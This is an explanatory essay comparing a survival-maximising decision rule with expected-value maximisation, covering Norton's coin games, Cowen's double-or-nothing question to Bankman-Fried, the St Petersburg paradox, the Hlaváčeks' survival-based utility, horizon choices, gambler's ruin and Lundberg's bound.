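# Choosing by the chance of survival instead of expected value when deploying risky technology

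## What the rule says and how it differs from expected value

Someone who follows the survival rule when making a decision under risk chooses the option most likely to leave them able to go on, even when another option has a higher expected payoff. Being unable to go on is called ruin, which means bankruptcy for a gambler or a firm, death for a person, and extinction for a species. Gamblers, insurers and traders have long worked with the probability of ruin, and the same reasoning applies to anyone deciding whether to release a technology whose worst outcome nobody could undo.

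The usual alternative is to maximise expected value, which means multiplying each possible payoff by its probability, adding up the products and picking the option with the largest sum. The two rules often agree. For example, declining to play roulette is the right choice under both. They differ when a gamble pays well on average but can ruin the person who takes it.

### Expected value, variance and ruin

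In *Paradoxes For Probability*, the philosopher of science John Norton describes a series of coin-tossing games that all have an expected value of +$1 but differ in how much the player can win or lose. He names each game after the number of dollars the player loses on tails. In Game 10, heads wins $12 and tails loses $10, so the expected value is ½ × $12 − ½ × $10 = +$1. The last two columns below give the chance that a player with $500, or with $2 million, still has money after one toss.

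| Game | Heads | Tails | Expected value | Standard deviation | Survival with $500 | Survival with $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$3 | −$1 | +$1 | $2 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | +$12 | −$10 | +$1 | $11 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | +$102 | −$100 | +$1 | $101 | 100% | 100% |
| 1000 | +$1,002 | −$1,000 | +$1 | $1,001 | 50% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | +$1,000,002 | −$1,000,000 | +$1 | $1,000,001 | 50% | 100% |

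The games differ in variance, which measures how widely the outcomes scatter around the expected value. Variance is the probability-weighted average of the squared distances between the outcomes and the expected value. Both outcomes of Game 10 are $11 away from its expected value of +$1, so its variance is 121. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, $11 in this case, and has the advantage of being in dollars.

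Norton remarks that few people would treat these games alike. The expected gain from ten plays of Game 1,000,000 is $10, but the player gains exactly that amount only with five heads and five tails, which has a probability of just 0.246. Otherwise, the player ends up millions ahead or millions behind.

Variance matters because of what a loss does to the person who bears it. Nobody has reason to refuse a free ticket that pays either nothing or $2 million, even though its variance is enormous. The player with $2 million can absorb a loss in any game in the table. For the player with $500, the consequences of losing change between Game 100 and Game 1000 in a way that expected value does not reflect. Norton says the decision depends on the player's appetite for uncertainty and their "willingness and capacity to sustain the possible losses".

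He thinks the strongest reason to be guided by expected value is that the average return settles close to it over many repetitions. The operator of a large fleet can therefore skip insurance and pay for the occasional crash out of funds, while the owner of one car buys insurance even though the policy loses money on average. But ruin ends the repetitions. The player with $500 who loses at Game 1000 cannot play the later tosses that would have pulled the average back towards +$1.

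Choosing by expected value seems reasonable even for gambles that never repeat, provided each is small compared with what the chooser has. A person or firm faces many different gambles over time, and one that accepts all the favourable ones will usually come out ahead. This reasoning does not apply to a gamble so large that losing it would rule out any later ones.

### The rule as a formula

The chance of survival is defined only over a stated period, called the horizon and written T. For example, a trader with $1,000 who has an even chance of losing $200 on each trade cannot be ruined in four trades. Over five trades, there is a 1 in 32 chance of losing every time, so the chance of survival drops from 100% to about 97%, even though the risk of each trade is the same.

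With that settled, the survival rule is:

> choose the option *a* that maximises P(no ruin by time T | *a*)

The rule selects the option *a* that gives the chooser the highest probability of avoiding ruin before the horizon. Payoffs matter only through their effect on ruin. A gain of one dollar and a gain of a billion dollars count the same if both leave the chooser able to continue, so the rule amounts to giving survival a utility of 1 and ruin a utility of 0. When two options offer the same chance of survival, the chooser needs another standard to decide between them, and expected value is the obvious one.

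### Cowen's question to Bankman-Fried

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was giving away large sums on utilitarian grounds. In the transcript, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite, someone who judges actions by the total happiness they produce. Cowen asked whether a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means preferring the option with the higher expected value however widely its outcomes vary. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it.

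Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Would he play, and keep playing, double or nothing?

Call the starting value 1. Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 and the chance of survival by 0.51.

| Rounds | Expected value | Chance that anything is left | Value if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
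| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 3.5% | 32 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 |

After ten rounds the expected value has grown by about 22%, but all of that expected value comes from a single outcome with a probability of about 1 in 840. Someone maximising expected value plays all ten rounds, while someone following the survival rule refuses the first because refusing keeps the chance of surviving the game at 100%.

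Bankman-Fried assumed that the two Earths lay in universes that did not interact. In a shared universe, people from the first Earth might eventually have colonised the second anyway, so a copy would not double the value. This assumption matters because the game is favourable only if 0.51 times the value after a win exceeds the value of the first Earth. The second Earth therefore has to be worth more than 96% as much as the first. Anyone who thinks a duplicate adds less than that can refuse the game on expected value alone.

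Cowen asked Bankman-Fried to hold all that constant. Bankman-Fried added that one might wonder how anybody could know such odds, then told him to "take the pure hypothetical", which Cowen treated as a yes. Cowen asked whether this risked leading to nonexistence, as in the St Petersburg game (a coin-tossing game with an infinite expected payoff). Bankman-Fried replied, "Well, not necessarily," and said it might equally lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

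The arithmetic is correct. For any fixed number of rounds, the expected value is above 1 and there is a real chance of reaching the enormously valuable existence. The problem lies in Cowen's phrase "keep on playing", because a player who never stops is certain to lose everything eventually, even though each further round is favourable by itself. A defender of expected value can reply that a sensible player fixes the last round in advance, but the calculation that favours playing ten rounds also favours eleven over ten, and it gives no reason to stop at any point. Bankman-Fried did say a little later in the conversation that expected-value reasoning runs into difficulty with infinite quantities, and that he knew of nobody with a good account of them.

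The exchange came up again after FTX collapsed in November 2022 and a jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud. At his sentencing in March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan cited testimony from Caroline Ellison, a fellow executive and former girlfriend, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fallen crypto mogul Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison* (2024). Bankman-Fried had told her he would happily flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made the world twice as good. If the coin is fair, flipping it has the same expected value as not flipping it, so a risk-neutral person would be indifferent. Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024) reports the condition as "at least" twice as good. Ellison also testified that he called himself "truly risk neutral", according to Coinage's *Inside the Courtroom Where SBF Was Sentenced to 25 Years*. Cowen (2024) reprinted the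 interview beside the judge's remark about the coin in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026).

None of this refutes expected value as a decision rule. One collapse is weak evidence of whether the odds were good beforehand. Bankman-Fried was also spending depositors' money without their knowledge, and an expected value calculation that included their losses might well have come out against it. But the testimony makes Cowen's question harder to dismiss as hypothetical, because a man who controlled billions of dollars seems to have reasoned this way about his business.

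### Whether people avoid ruin, and whether they should

Arguments about survival tend to conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that people avoid ruin, that they should avoid it, and that avoiding it should take priority over everything else.

Oprea (2014), in *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, tested whether people avoid ruin by giving laboratory subjects a cash reserve that rose and fell at random and letting them withdraw earnings from it. Withdrawing aggressively exposed them to bankruptcy. In one version of the task, the policy with the highest expected earnings also gave good odds of survival, and subjects moved decisively towards it. In another version, earnings and survival conflicted sharply. There, subjects persistently kept too much cash in the reserve, which lowered their expected earnings. Changing the feedback, parameters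 and framing did not correct this.

Ordinary dislike of variance cannot explain the hoarding. Oprea's online supplement to the paper (2014) reports that subjects who hoarded faced a wider spread of earnings than the optimal policy would have given them, which they accepted for a better chance of survival. This is good evidence that people care about ruin itself, though not that they are right to. Oprea calls the behaviour a bias because the subjects lost money by it.

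A defender of expected value can mostly accept that people should avoid ruin. Ruin eliminates every later payoff, so a complete calculation already includes it as a very large loss. But the defender thinks a large enough gain could still outweigh that loss.

The survival rule is distinctive because it ranks survival above everything else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a similar principle in ethics, called maxipok. Under maxipok, people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Such catastrophes include extinction and any permanent, drastic destruction of humanity's potential. Bostrom treated the principle as compatible with expected value. As Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* recounts, he argued that existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for risk-neutral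 utilitarians, because the future at stake is so large that few other gains can compete with making it safer.

Forethought's *Against Maxipok* gives a case where putting survival first goes wrong. Suppose a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but would also lock in authoritarian control and make the whole future 5% less valuable. If the future under the status quo is worth V provided extinction is avoided, the status quo has an expected value of 0.99V and the world government 0.95V. Expected value therefore favours the status quo, while the survival rule favours the world government. The survival rule would still favour it if the future lost half its value, as long as nobody counted that loss as ruin.

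A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum page for *Against Maxipok* objected that this holds maxipok to the wrong standard. Bostrom called it at best a rule of thumb, and a rule of thumb should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might adopt. That is a fair defence of maxipok, but it means giving up the claim that survival always comes first, and anyone who wants to keep that claim has to accept the world government.

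### Applying the rule

Suppose a player has $1,500 and can refuse Norton's Game 1000, play it once, or commit to playing it twice.

1. Define ruin and fix the horizon. Here ruin is owing more than one has, and the horizon is the end of the evening.

2. Calculate the chance of survival for each option. Refusing gives 100%. So does a single toss, because tails would leave $500. Two tosses could cost $2,000, with probability ¼, so the chance of survival is 75%.

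3. Compare the options. Refusing and playing once tie on survival, and expected value breaks the tie in favour of playing once, which is worth +$1. Playing twice has the highest expected value of the three, +$2, and the rule rejects it.

4. Decide what gain, if any, could justify a lower chance of survival. In its strict form the rule allows none. Hardly anyone lives that way (people drive to work), so a chooser who means to make exceptions does better to name the price before seeing the offer. One extra expected dollar for a quarter of the chance of survival would be a terrible price.

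5. Try to shrink the gamble. If the player can have a hundred tosses of Game 10 instead, the expected value rises to +$100 and the worst possible loss is $1,000, so ruin is impossible. There is still a chance of about 18% of finishing the evening behind. Kelly betting, which sets each stake at the fraction of wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run, is a systematic way of choosing the size. Some gambles come in one size only: in Cowen's game the stake is everything there is.

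## How the rule came out of the St Petersburg problem

The St Petersburg game, which Cowen mentioned to Bankman-Fried, has been the standard test case for expected value since the eighteenth century. Several people who tried to solve it ended up asking how much the player can afford to lose. Two Czech economists, Jiří and Michal Hlaváček, later analysed it with a theory in which people maximise their chance of economic survival.

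### The game and its first solutions

The player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, the prize is 2ⁿ dollars, which means $2 for a head on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The chance that the first head comes on toss n is 1 in 2ⁿ, so each possible length of game adds exactly one dollar to the expected value:

> ½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

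The sum grows without limit, so someone who chooses by expected value should pay any finite price for a single play, even though there is a ¾ chance that the prize is $4 or less. The philosopher Ian Hacking remarked that few people would pay even $25.

*The St. Petersburg Paradox*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the problem to a letter that Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote to the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort in September 1713. In Bernoulli's version, the player rolls a die until a six comes up. Montmort replied that such problems "have no difficulty" and never did the sum, which would have shown him that the expected value was infinite.

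Gabriel Cramer of Geneva simplified the game to coin tosses in 1728 and offered an explanation. Sensible people, he wrote, value money by the use they can make of it, and he would get no more pleasure from a gigantic prize than from 10 or 20 million coins. Such a ceiling makes the value of the game finite. If money beyond 2²⁴ dollars (about $16.8 million) is worth nothing to the player, the first 24 tosses contribute $1 each and all later tosses together add $1, so the game is worth $25. Cramer added that the value can be finite even without a ceiling. If the worth of a prize grows as the square root of its amount, his version of the game, in which the prize starts at one coin, is worth about 2.9 coins.

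Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, published a similar solution in 1738 in the journal of the St Petersburg academy, which gave the problem its name. He proposed that the value of a fortune to its owner rises with its logarithm, so every doubling adds the same value. He applied this rule to the player's whole fortune, whereas Cramer had considered only the prize. The highest acceptable price for the game then rises with the player's wealth, from $7.79 for someone with $100 to $10.95 for someone with $1,000 and $20.88 for a millionaire.

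The logarithm also falls without limit as a fortune approaches zero, so a player who follows Bernoulli's formula refuses any gamble with a chance of losing everything, however small that chance and however large the finite prize. Bernoulli was writing about the worth of money and did not present this as a rule about survival.

Another, much simpler reason to refuse $25 is that the bank may not be able to pay. If the bank has $1.05 million and the game stops when it can no longer cover the next prize, the expected value is only $20. A bank with $1.075 billion raises that to $30. For this reason, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey called anyone who offers the game a liar. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson answered, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, that any chance at all of the bank keeping its promise makes the expected value infinite again. They are right, but their answer matters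 only to a player who thinks a bank with unlimited money is possible. With an ordinary bank, the expected value is modest, and people who refuse $25 may simply have understood that the bank's money is limited.

### Answers that point to ruin

The French naturalist Buffon argued in 1777 that a theory of rational choice must match what reasonable people do, and that reasonable people ignore events that are unlikely enough. Mortality tables gave a man of 56 a 1 in 10,189 chance of dying in the next 24 hours, and such a man gave it no thought, so Buffon proposed to ignore anything less likely than 1 in 10,000. In the St Petersburg game, this removes every prize after the thirteenth toss and makes the game worth $13. The mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert also rejected expected value as a rule for making decisions, and he doubted that very long runs of tails belonged in the calculation.

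This principle is risky for anyone who worries about ruin, because it ignores small chances of catastrophe as well as small chances of a fortune. Which risks it ignores also depends on the period considered. If the man of 56 ignores a 1 in 10,189 risk of dying every day for a year, he has ignored about a 3.5% chance of dying that year.

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes gave several reasons for declining the game. The bank might not pay, and a person might have no use for so much money. He also thought it irrational to risk a very large sum for an infinitely larger one that the player has almost no chance of getting. More generally, he held that an option could be risky enough to reject even if its expected value was enormous. This resembles the survival rule, but Keynes did not say how much risk is too much, and his reasoning applies equally to a billionaire who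 would hardly notice losing the stake.

In *Choice and Chance*, the English mathematician William Allen Whitworth traced the harm of gambling to the prospect of running out of money to gamble with. By 1870 he had a solution to the St Petersburg problem in which each result multiplies the player's fortune. A loss of 50% followed by a gain of 50% leaves three quarters of the original sum, so a series of bets that each look fair can shrink a player's fortune. The mathematics is close to Bernoulli's logarithm, and the physicist Ole Peters returned to the same idea in 2011. But Whitworth sought the price at which a fortune is maintained over many plays, and a player who wants the best chance of avoiding ruin may need to pay less than that, or not play.

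In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais explicitly included the chance of ruin in the decision. His prudent person first fixes a maximum loss, then weighs the expected gain against the chance of ruin. Of all these writers, Allais comes closest to the survival rule, but his prudent person may accept a higher chance of ruin if the gain is large enough, which the strict rule never allows.

### The survival rule applied to the game

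None of these writers told the player simply to take the option most likely to avoid ruin.

A player who has $100 and counts as ruined with less than $20 can pay up to $82 for one play and be sure of surviving it, because the smallest prize is $2. Above that price, survival depends on how long the coin keeps landing tails.

| Price of one play | Tosses needed to avoid ruin | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
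| up to $82 | any result will do | 100% |
| $83–84 | first head on toss 2 or later | 50% |
| $85–88 | toss 3 or later | 25% |
| $89–96 | toss 4 or later | 12.5% |
| $97–100 | toss 5 or later | 6.25% |

Refusing to play gives a 100% chance of survival, and so does paying any price up to $82. The rule therefore sets a maximum price but doesn't choose between refusing and paying any amount up to that maximum. If expected value breaks the tie, the player should play even at $82, because the expected value is infinite at every price. This is a terrible purchase by ordinary standards, since the prize is smaller than the price in 63 plays out of 64.

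The rule does not explain why people refuse to pay $25, because at that price the worst possible result leaves this player with $77, far from ruin.

Repetition explains part of the reluctance to play. A player who pays $25 loses money in 15 plays out of 16, because the first four tosses must all land tails for the player to come out ahead. Someone who starts with $100 can survive three plays even if each ends at the first toss, since $31 would be left. The chance of surviving four plays is 48%, so someone who kept accepting the offer would more likely than not be ruined by the fourth play. That is a good reason to refuse for people who are deciding whether to make a habit of playing. Someone who knows the offer will never come again would probably refuse too, although this reason doesn't apply to them.

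### A chance of survival that rises with income

The plain rule's weakness here is its sharp cutoff at $20. The rule treats a player who ends with $21 as just as safe as one who ends with $21 million, even though a single unexpected bill could ruin the first player.

Hlaváček and Hlaváček (2004), in *Petrohradský paradox a kardinální funkce užitku* ("St Petersburg paradox and cardinal utility function"), replaced the edge with a slope. They proposed a utility function for the player based on a Pareto distribution of the probability of economic downfall. The Pareto distribution is a lopsided curve that economists first used to describe how unequally people hold wealth. The version that Hlaváček and Hlaváček (2013), in *Generalized Microeconomics*, use through most of their book gives someone with income d and subsistence level b the following chance of survival:

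> (d − b)/d if d is greater than b, and 0 otherwise

The chance of survival is the margin above subsistence as a share of income. It is zero for someone who earns exactly the subsistence level, 50% for someone who earns twice that level, and 90% for someone who earns ten times that level. It approaches 100% as income rises but never reaches it.

Applying this to the St Petersburg game is straightforward. Let the subsistence level be $2 and let the player live on the prize alone. A head on the first toss pays $2, which is only subsistence, so it adds nothing. A head on the second toss pays $4 and gives a survival chance of ½. The third toss gives ¾, the fourth ⅞, and so on. Weighting each by its probability gives:

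> ¼ × ½ + ⅛ × ¾ + 1/16 × ⅞ + … = ⅓

A sure income of $3 also gives a chance of ⅓, since (3 − 2)/3 = ⅓. The player should therefore be indifferent between a sure $3 and the game, even though the game's expected value is infinite. Larger prizes cannot bring the paradox back, because no prize can raise a chance of survival above 1. Bernoulli's logarithm has no upper limit, and the mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934 that larger prizes can bring the paradox back when it is used.

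The formula also gives sensible prices for players who already have money. The table compares the highest acceptable price under the Pareto formula with the highest under Bernoulli's, using a player's total fortune as the income d.

| Fortune | Pareto formula | Bernoulli's logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $6.49 | $7.79 |
| $1,000 | $9.55 | $10.95 |
| $1 million | $19.43 | $20.88 |

This is the first of the survival calculations under which even a millionaire refuses to pay $25. But the subsistence level doesn't affect these prices as long as no result of the game takes the player below it. The player with $100 pays up to $6.49 whether subsistence costs $5 or $50. The formula can be rewritten as 1 − b/d, where b is the subsistence level. Changing b changes the shortfall b/d in the same proportion for every outcome, so it doesn't affect whether playing is better than refusing. The low prices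 come from the curvature of the formula, as they do in Bernoulli's solution. The result can be interpreted as a chance of survival, but in this range the player behaves like any cautious person who values each extra dollar less than the one before.

The subsistence level matters for players near or below it. Someone with $10 who needs more than $20 has no chance of survival if they keep the money. Paying all $10 for one play raises that chance to about 3.6%, so staking everything is the better choice under the formula. Under Bernoulli's logarithm, refusing is better at that price. One advantage of their function, according to Hlaváček and Hlaváček, is that it explains why players below the survival boundary seek risk while richer players avoid it.

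### Who buys insurance

One way to check the idea against ordinary behaviour is to look at who buys insurance. Hlaváček and Hlaváček (2006), in *Poptávková funkce na trhu s pojištěním* ("Demand for insurance"), compared three models of this choice. In their expected-utility model, the poorest people are the most interested in insurance. In the model based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles, the poorest stay uninsured because they like risk. In the third model, people maximise their chance of survival, and neither the very rich nor the very poor buy insurance.

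For example, three people each face a 10% chance of losing $30, and a policy that covers the loss costs $4. Each needs $20 to subsist. The average loss is $3, so a buyer loses $1 on average by taking the policy, and most policies likewise cost more than they pay out on average.

| Income | Survival without insurance | Survival with insurance | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24 | 15% | 0% | stay uninsured |
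| $60 | 63.3% | 64.3% | insure |
| $1,000 | 97.994% | 97.992% | stay uninsured |

The premium alone takes the poorest person down to subsistence. The richest can absorb the loss and would only be giving away money by insuring, like the operator of a large fleet in Norton's example. The person in the middle gains from insuring, but would have no reason to do so under the plain rule with a fixed ruin level of $20, because even an uninsured loss leaves $30.

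Hlaváček and Hlaváček argue that this pattern matches who actually holds insurance better than the other two models do. If so, it is weak evidence that the formula describes behaviour, since poor people may go without insurance for many other reasons, such as having no cash when the premium is due.

*Problém "principál - agent"* (Hlaváček and Hlaváček, 2006) also replaces expected income with survival as the aim, in models where one party to a contract knows more than the other. In standard models of this kind, customers who know they are bad risks can prevent an insurer from offering everyone the same full cover. When the aim was survival, such a contract could hold in equilibrium, and the effect of unequal information weakened or disappeared.

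### From one game to a general principle

The general principle came before the work on the St Petersburg game. In *Zobecněný princip chování firmy v tržní ekonomice* ("Generalized principle of firms' behavior in market economy"), Hlaváček (2000) proposed that firms minimise the danger of having to leave the market. He described six models, three with a single danger and three with two. When insufficient profit is the only danger, the firm maximises profit, as in standard economics.

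*Generalized Coase Theorem* (Hlaváček and Hlaváček, 2011), an article on bargaining over pollution, makes the corresponding claim that people maximise income if low income is the only threat. This holds when each option's income is certain, because a higher income then always gives a higher chance of survival. It fails when incomes are uncertain. In the St Petersburg game, low income is also the only threat, yet the player values an infinite expected income at $3.

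The principle departs most clearly from maximising profit when a firm faces several threats at once, as most firms do. Suppose a firm has $100 to divide between its owners and its workers. The owners close it if they get $10 or less, and the workers leave if they get $40 or less. If the Pareto formula applies to each threat and the two are independent, the firm's chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. It is highest, at about 29%, when the owners get $29 and the workers $71. If the firm pays its workers $41 and keeps $59 as profit, its chance is only 2%.

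Hlaváček and Hlaváček object to profit maximisation on these grounds. They argue that it pushes a firm to the edge of what is technically, legally or socially possible, where a small change in circumstances can bring it down. If the workers in the example turned out to need $42, the profit-maximising firm would lose them.

(One detail in the book needs correcting. It gives adding up the probabilities of extinction as a way to combine independent threats, but two threats of 60% each would then add up to 120%. Multiplying the chances of survival, as above, gives 16%.)

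Hlaváček and Hlaváček describe the probability of survival as subjective, meaning how threatened a person feels, and they assume the shape of the curve. The numbers would be implausible as forecasts, since the formula gives a firm that has found its best policy a 29% chance of survival and a household earning twice its subsistence level an even chance. The formula also doesn't specify a time period, so the same income gives the same chance of survival over a month as over thirty years. Anyone using it for a real decision would first have to tie it to a stated period and to records of how often people or firms in that position fail.

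The main argument given for the principle is Darwinian. People and firms need not think about survival explicitly, but those that act against it disappear, so those that remain after a long time will have behaved as though they were maximising their chance of survival.

Natural selection does not reliably favour the most cautious, however. Imagine 1,000 cautious firms that never fail and never grow, and 1,000 bold firms that each have a 10% chance of failing every year and otherwise split into two equally bold firms. The number of bold firms grows by an average of 80% a year. After ten years there are still 1,000 cautious firms and around 357,000 bold ones, even though each bold firm was much less likely to last the decade. Selection in this case favours growth, and nearly all the surviving firms take risks.

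This result depends on the bold firms failing independently of one another. If instead there is a 10% chance each year that one event destroys them all, their average number after ten years is the same, but there is only a 35% chance that any are left. Over a long enough period the cautious firms are almost certain to be the only survivors. The Darwinian argument is therefore much stronger for dangers that strike all the bold firms at once than for the ordinary bankruptcies the theory was meant to explain.

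## Defining ruin and calculating the chance of avoiding it

The chance of survival depends on what counts as ruin, whose ruin it is and the period considered. Each of these decisions can change which option ranks as safest, so a careful chooser makes them before looking at the odds.

### What counts as ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, define ruin as a loss from which there is no recovery. They treat it as an absorbing barrier, a threshold that permanently ends a process the first time it is reached. Extinction is such a barrier for a species. A gambler who loses his fortune is a less clear case because, as they point out, he can work to earn a new stake. Many firms also keep trading after bankruptcy.

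Changing the threshold for ruin can change which option is safer. Suppose a firm must choose between two ventures. The first has a 2% chance of wiping the firm out and otherwise does no harm. The second cannot wipe it out but has a 10% chance of costing it 60% of its capital. The second is safer if ruin means losing everything (a 100% chance of avoiding ruin against 98%), but the first is safer if ruin means losing more than half the capital (98% against 90%). The economist A. D. Roy called such a threshold the disaster level, and the survival rule does not determine where to set it.

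The definition of ruin also determines the result in the world-government case in *Against Maxipok*. If permanent authoritarian control counts as ruin, choosing the world government leaves no chance of avoiding ruin, so the rule excludes it.

A society's collapse is hard to classify as ruin because it might not be permanent. One approach is to multiply the chance of collapse by the chance that society never recovers. A 5% chance of a collapse with an 80% chance of recovery then adds 1 percentage point to the chance of ruin, half as much as a 2% chance of extinction. The 80% is a guess, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that recovery is either impossible or certain. Taleb and colleagues also warn that people often mistake local harm for ruin and overreact, like a patient who has dangerous surgery to remove a benign growth.

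### Whose ruin

Suppose a firm has a 40% chance of going bankrupt if it holds back a new product and a 10% chance if it releases the product, but release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. If the firm's managers apply the survival rule to the firm, they release the product, because that raises the firm's chance of survival from 60% to 89.9%, even counting the catastrophe, whereas they hold it back if they apply the rule to humanity. A government that expects to lose a war without a dangerous new weapon faces the same conflict between its own survival and humanity's.

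Taleb and colleagues distinguish decisions that risk an individual's ruin from those that risk a society's. Whether to risk losing a farm is mostly the farmer's own business, but policy makers are responsible for harm to society as a whole. A person who crosses the road at the wrong moment does not cause everyone else to do the same, so they argue that an individual's ordinary risks tell us little about what a society should accept. A sensible way to apply this is to calculate the chance of survival for the largest group that an option could destroy. The firm's possible bankruptcy then counts as an ordinary cost, from which society can recover.

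### Over what period

The background risk is the yearly chance of ruin if the chooser refuses the gamble. If it is a constant b > 0, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − b)ᵀ, which approaches zero as T grows. Over an infinite horizon, every option with a constant positive risk therefore has zero chance of survival, so the rule cannot rank them.

A finite horizon solves this, but its length matters. Suppose introducing a new technology carries a one-off 5% risk of ruin, but afterwards lowers the background risk from 0.2% to 0.1% a year.

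| Horizon | Survival if refused | Survival if accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| 50 years | 90.5% | 90.4% |
| 100 years | 81.9% | 86.0% |
| 1,000 years | 13.5% | 34.9% |
| forever | 0% | 0% |

Refusing is safer over any horizon up to 51 years, and accepting is safer over any longer one.

Another solution is to compare hazard rates, the chance of ruin in a given year for someone who has survived until then. Accepting is better by this standard because its yearly risk is 0.1% rather than 0.2%. But it would still be better by this standard if its one-off risk were 99%, because the lower yearly risk would make up for that after about 4,600 years. Comparing hazard rates therefore works only for options with similar one-off risks.

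A third option is to compare expected survival times, which does not require fixing a horizon. The expected time is about 500 years for refusing and 950 for accepting. But this brings expected value back in. Someone who maximised expected survival time would be indifferent between refusing and a coin toss that either causes immediate ruin or halves the background risk.

The finite horizon has to be long enough to include each option's delayed effects and short enough for the estimates to be informative. If doubling the horizon reverses the ranking of the options, the decision depends on how much the chooser cares about the later years, which a calculation of risk can't determine.

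### Repeated exposure

If an activity carries a risk p of ruin each time and the risks are independent, the chance of surviving n exposures is:

> (1 − p)ⁿ

If each exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin, the chance of survival is 99.0% after 100 exposures, 90.5% after 1,000, and about 37% after 10,000. It is close to 37% whenever a small risk of 1 in N is repeated N times. Someone who wants a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 exposures can accept a risk of only about 1 in 100,000 each time.

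If the risk changes from one exposure to the next, the chance of survival is the product of all the separate chances:

> (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

Over an infinite number of exposures, this product stays above zero if the risks have a finite sum and none of them is 100%. For example, if the risk is 1% in the first year and falls by a tenth every year after that, the risks add up to 10% and the chance of surviving forever is 90.5%. If the risk halves every year, the chance is 98.0%.

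Ruin can be certain eventually even if the annual risk approaches zero. This happens if the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, because the sum of the risks grows without limit. Even so, the chance of surviving a million years is about 87%. A constant risk of 0.1% a year also makes ruin certain eventually, but it leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years, compared with 93% for the falling risk. Over periods shorter than about 44 years, the constant risk is safer because the falling risk starts ten times higher.

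### Gambler's ruin

These calculations treat each exposure as either ruinous or harmless. Often a decision-maker has a reserve that absorbs ordinary losses, and ruin comes only when the reserve runs out. Blaise Pascal posed an early problem of this kind to Pierre de Fermat in 1656, and it later became known as gambler's ruin.

Take a gambler who bets one unit at a time, wins each bet with a 60% chance and never stops. Let r be the chance of ever falling one unit below the present reserve. There is a 40% chance that this happens on the first bet. Otherwise the gambler is one unit up and has to fall two units, which has a chance of r × r. So:

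> r = 0.4 + 0.6r²

The equation has two solutions, 1 and ⅔. The right one is ⅔, because the gambler gains 0.2 units per bet on average and so drifts away from ruin. Losing a reserve of k units means falling one unit k times, so the chance of ruin is (⅔)ᵏ. That chance is 13.2% with 5 units, 1.7% with 10 units and 0.03% with 20 units.

With a fair coin, the only solution is r = 1, so ruin is certain however large the reserve. A gambler therefore needs favourable odds to survive an endless series of bets, but favourable odds are not sufficient. Suppose the gambler raises the stake to a fifth of the reserve after every win and never lowers it after a loss. Five losses in a row are then enough for ruin, and a gambler who plays forever will eventually have such a run, even at favourable odds. A gambler who keeps the stake at one unit can survive because each bet becomes less dangerous as the reserve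 grows.

### Lundberg's bound

Insurers face the same problem with claims of varying size. In the standard model, which Behme, Klüppelberg and Reinert (2018), in *Ruin probabilities for risk processes in a bipartite network*, set out before extending it, an insurer starts with a reserve u and collects premiums at a steady rate c. Claims arrive at random at an average rate λ and have an average size μ. The ratio ρ = λμ/c is the share of premium income that goes on claims in the long run. If ρ is 1 or more, ruin is certain. If it is below 1 and very large claims are rare enough, the chance of ever being ruined obeys Lundberg's bound:

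> P(ruin) ≤ e^(−κu)

The adjustment coefficient κ measures how quickly extra reserve reduces the risk. Let L be the insurer's total loss so far, claims minus premiums. Then κ is the positive number for which the average of e^(κL) stays constant. Because L starts at zero, that average is always 1. Ruin requires a loss of at least u, at which point e^(κL) is at least e^(κu). The chance of ruin is therefore at most e^(−κu), since otherwise the ruined cases alone would push the average above 1. In the game with 60% odds, e^(−κ) is ⅔, so the bound is (⅔)ᵏ, which is the exact chance of ruin.

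If claims follow an exponential distribution, in which large claims quickly become rare, κ is (1 − ρ)/μ and the exact chance of ruin is ρ times the bound. Suppose an insurer expects ten claims a year averaging $1 million and collects $12.5 million in premiums, so ρ is 0.8.

| Reserve | Exact chance of ruin | Lundberg's bound |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10.8% | 13.5% |
| $20 million | 1.5% | 1.8% |
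| $40 million | 0.027% | 0.034% |

The profit margin matters as much as the reserve. If premiums fall to $11 million a year, the exact chance of ruin with a $20 million reserve rises from 1.5% to 14.8%.

According to *Lundberg-type inequalities for non-homogeneous risk models* (2020), exact answers like these exist only for exponential claims and for claims with a finite number of possible sizes, so an upper bound is useful.

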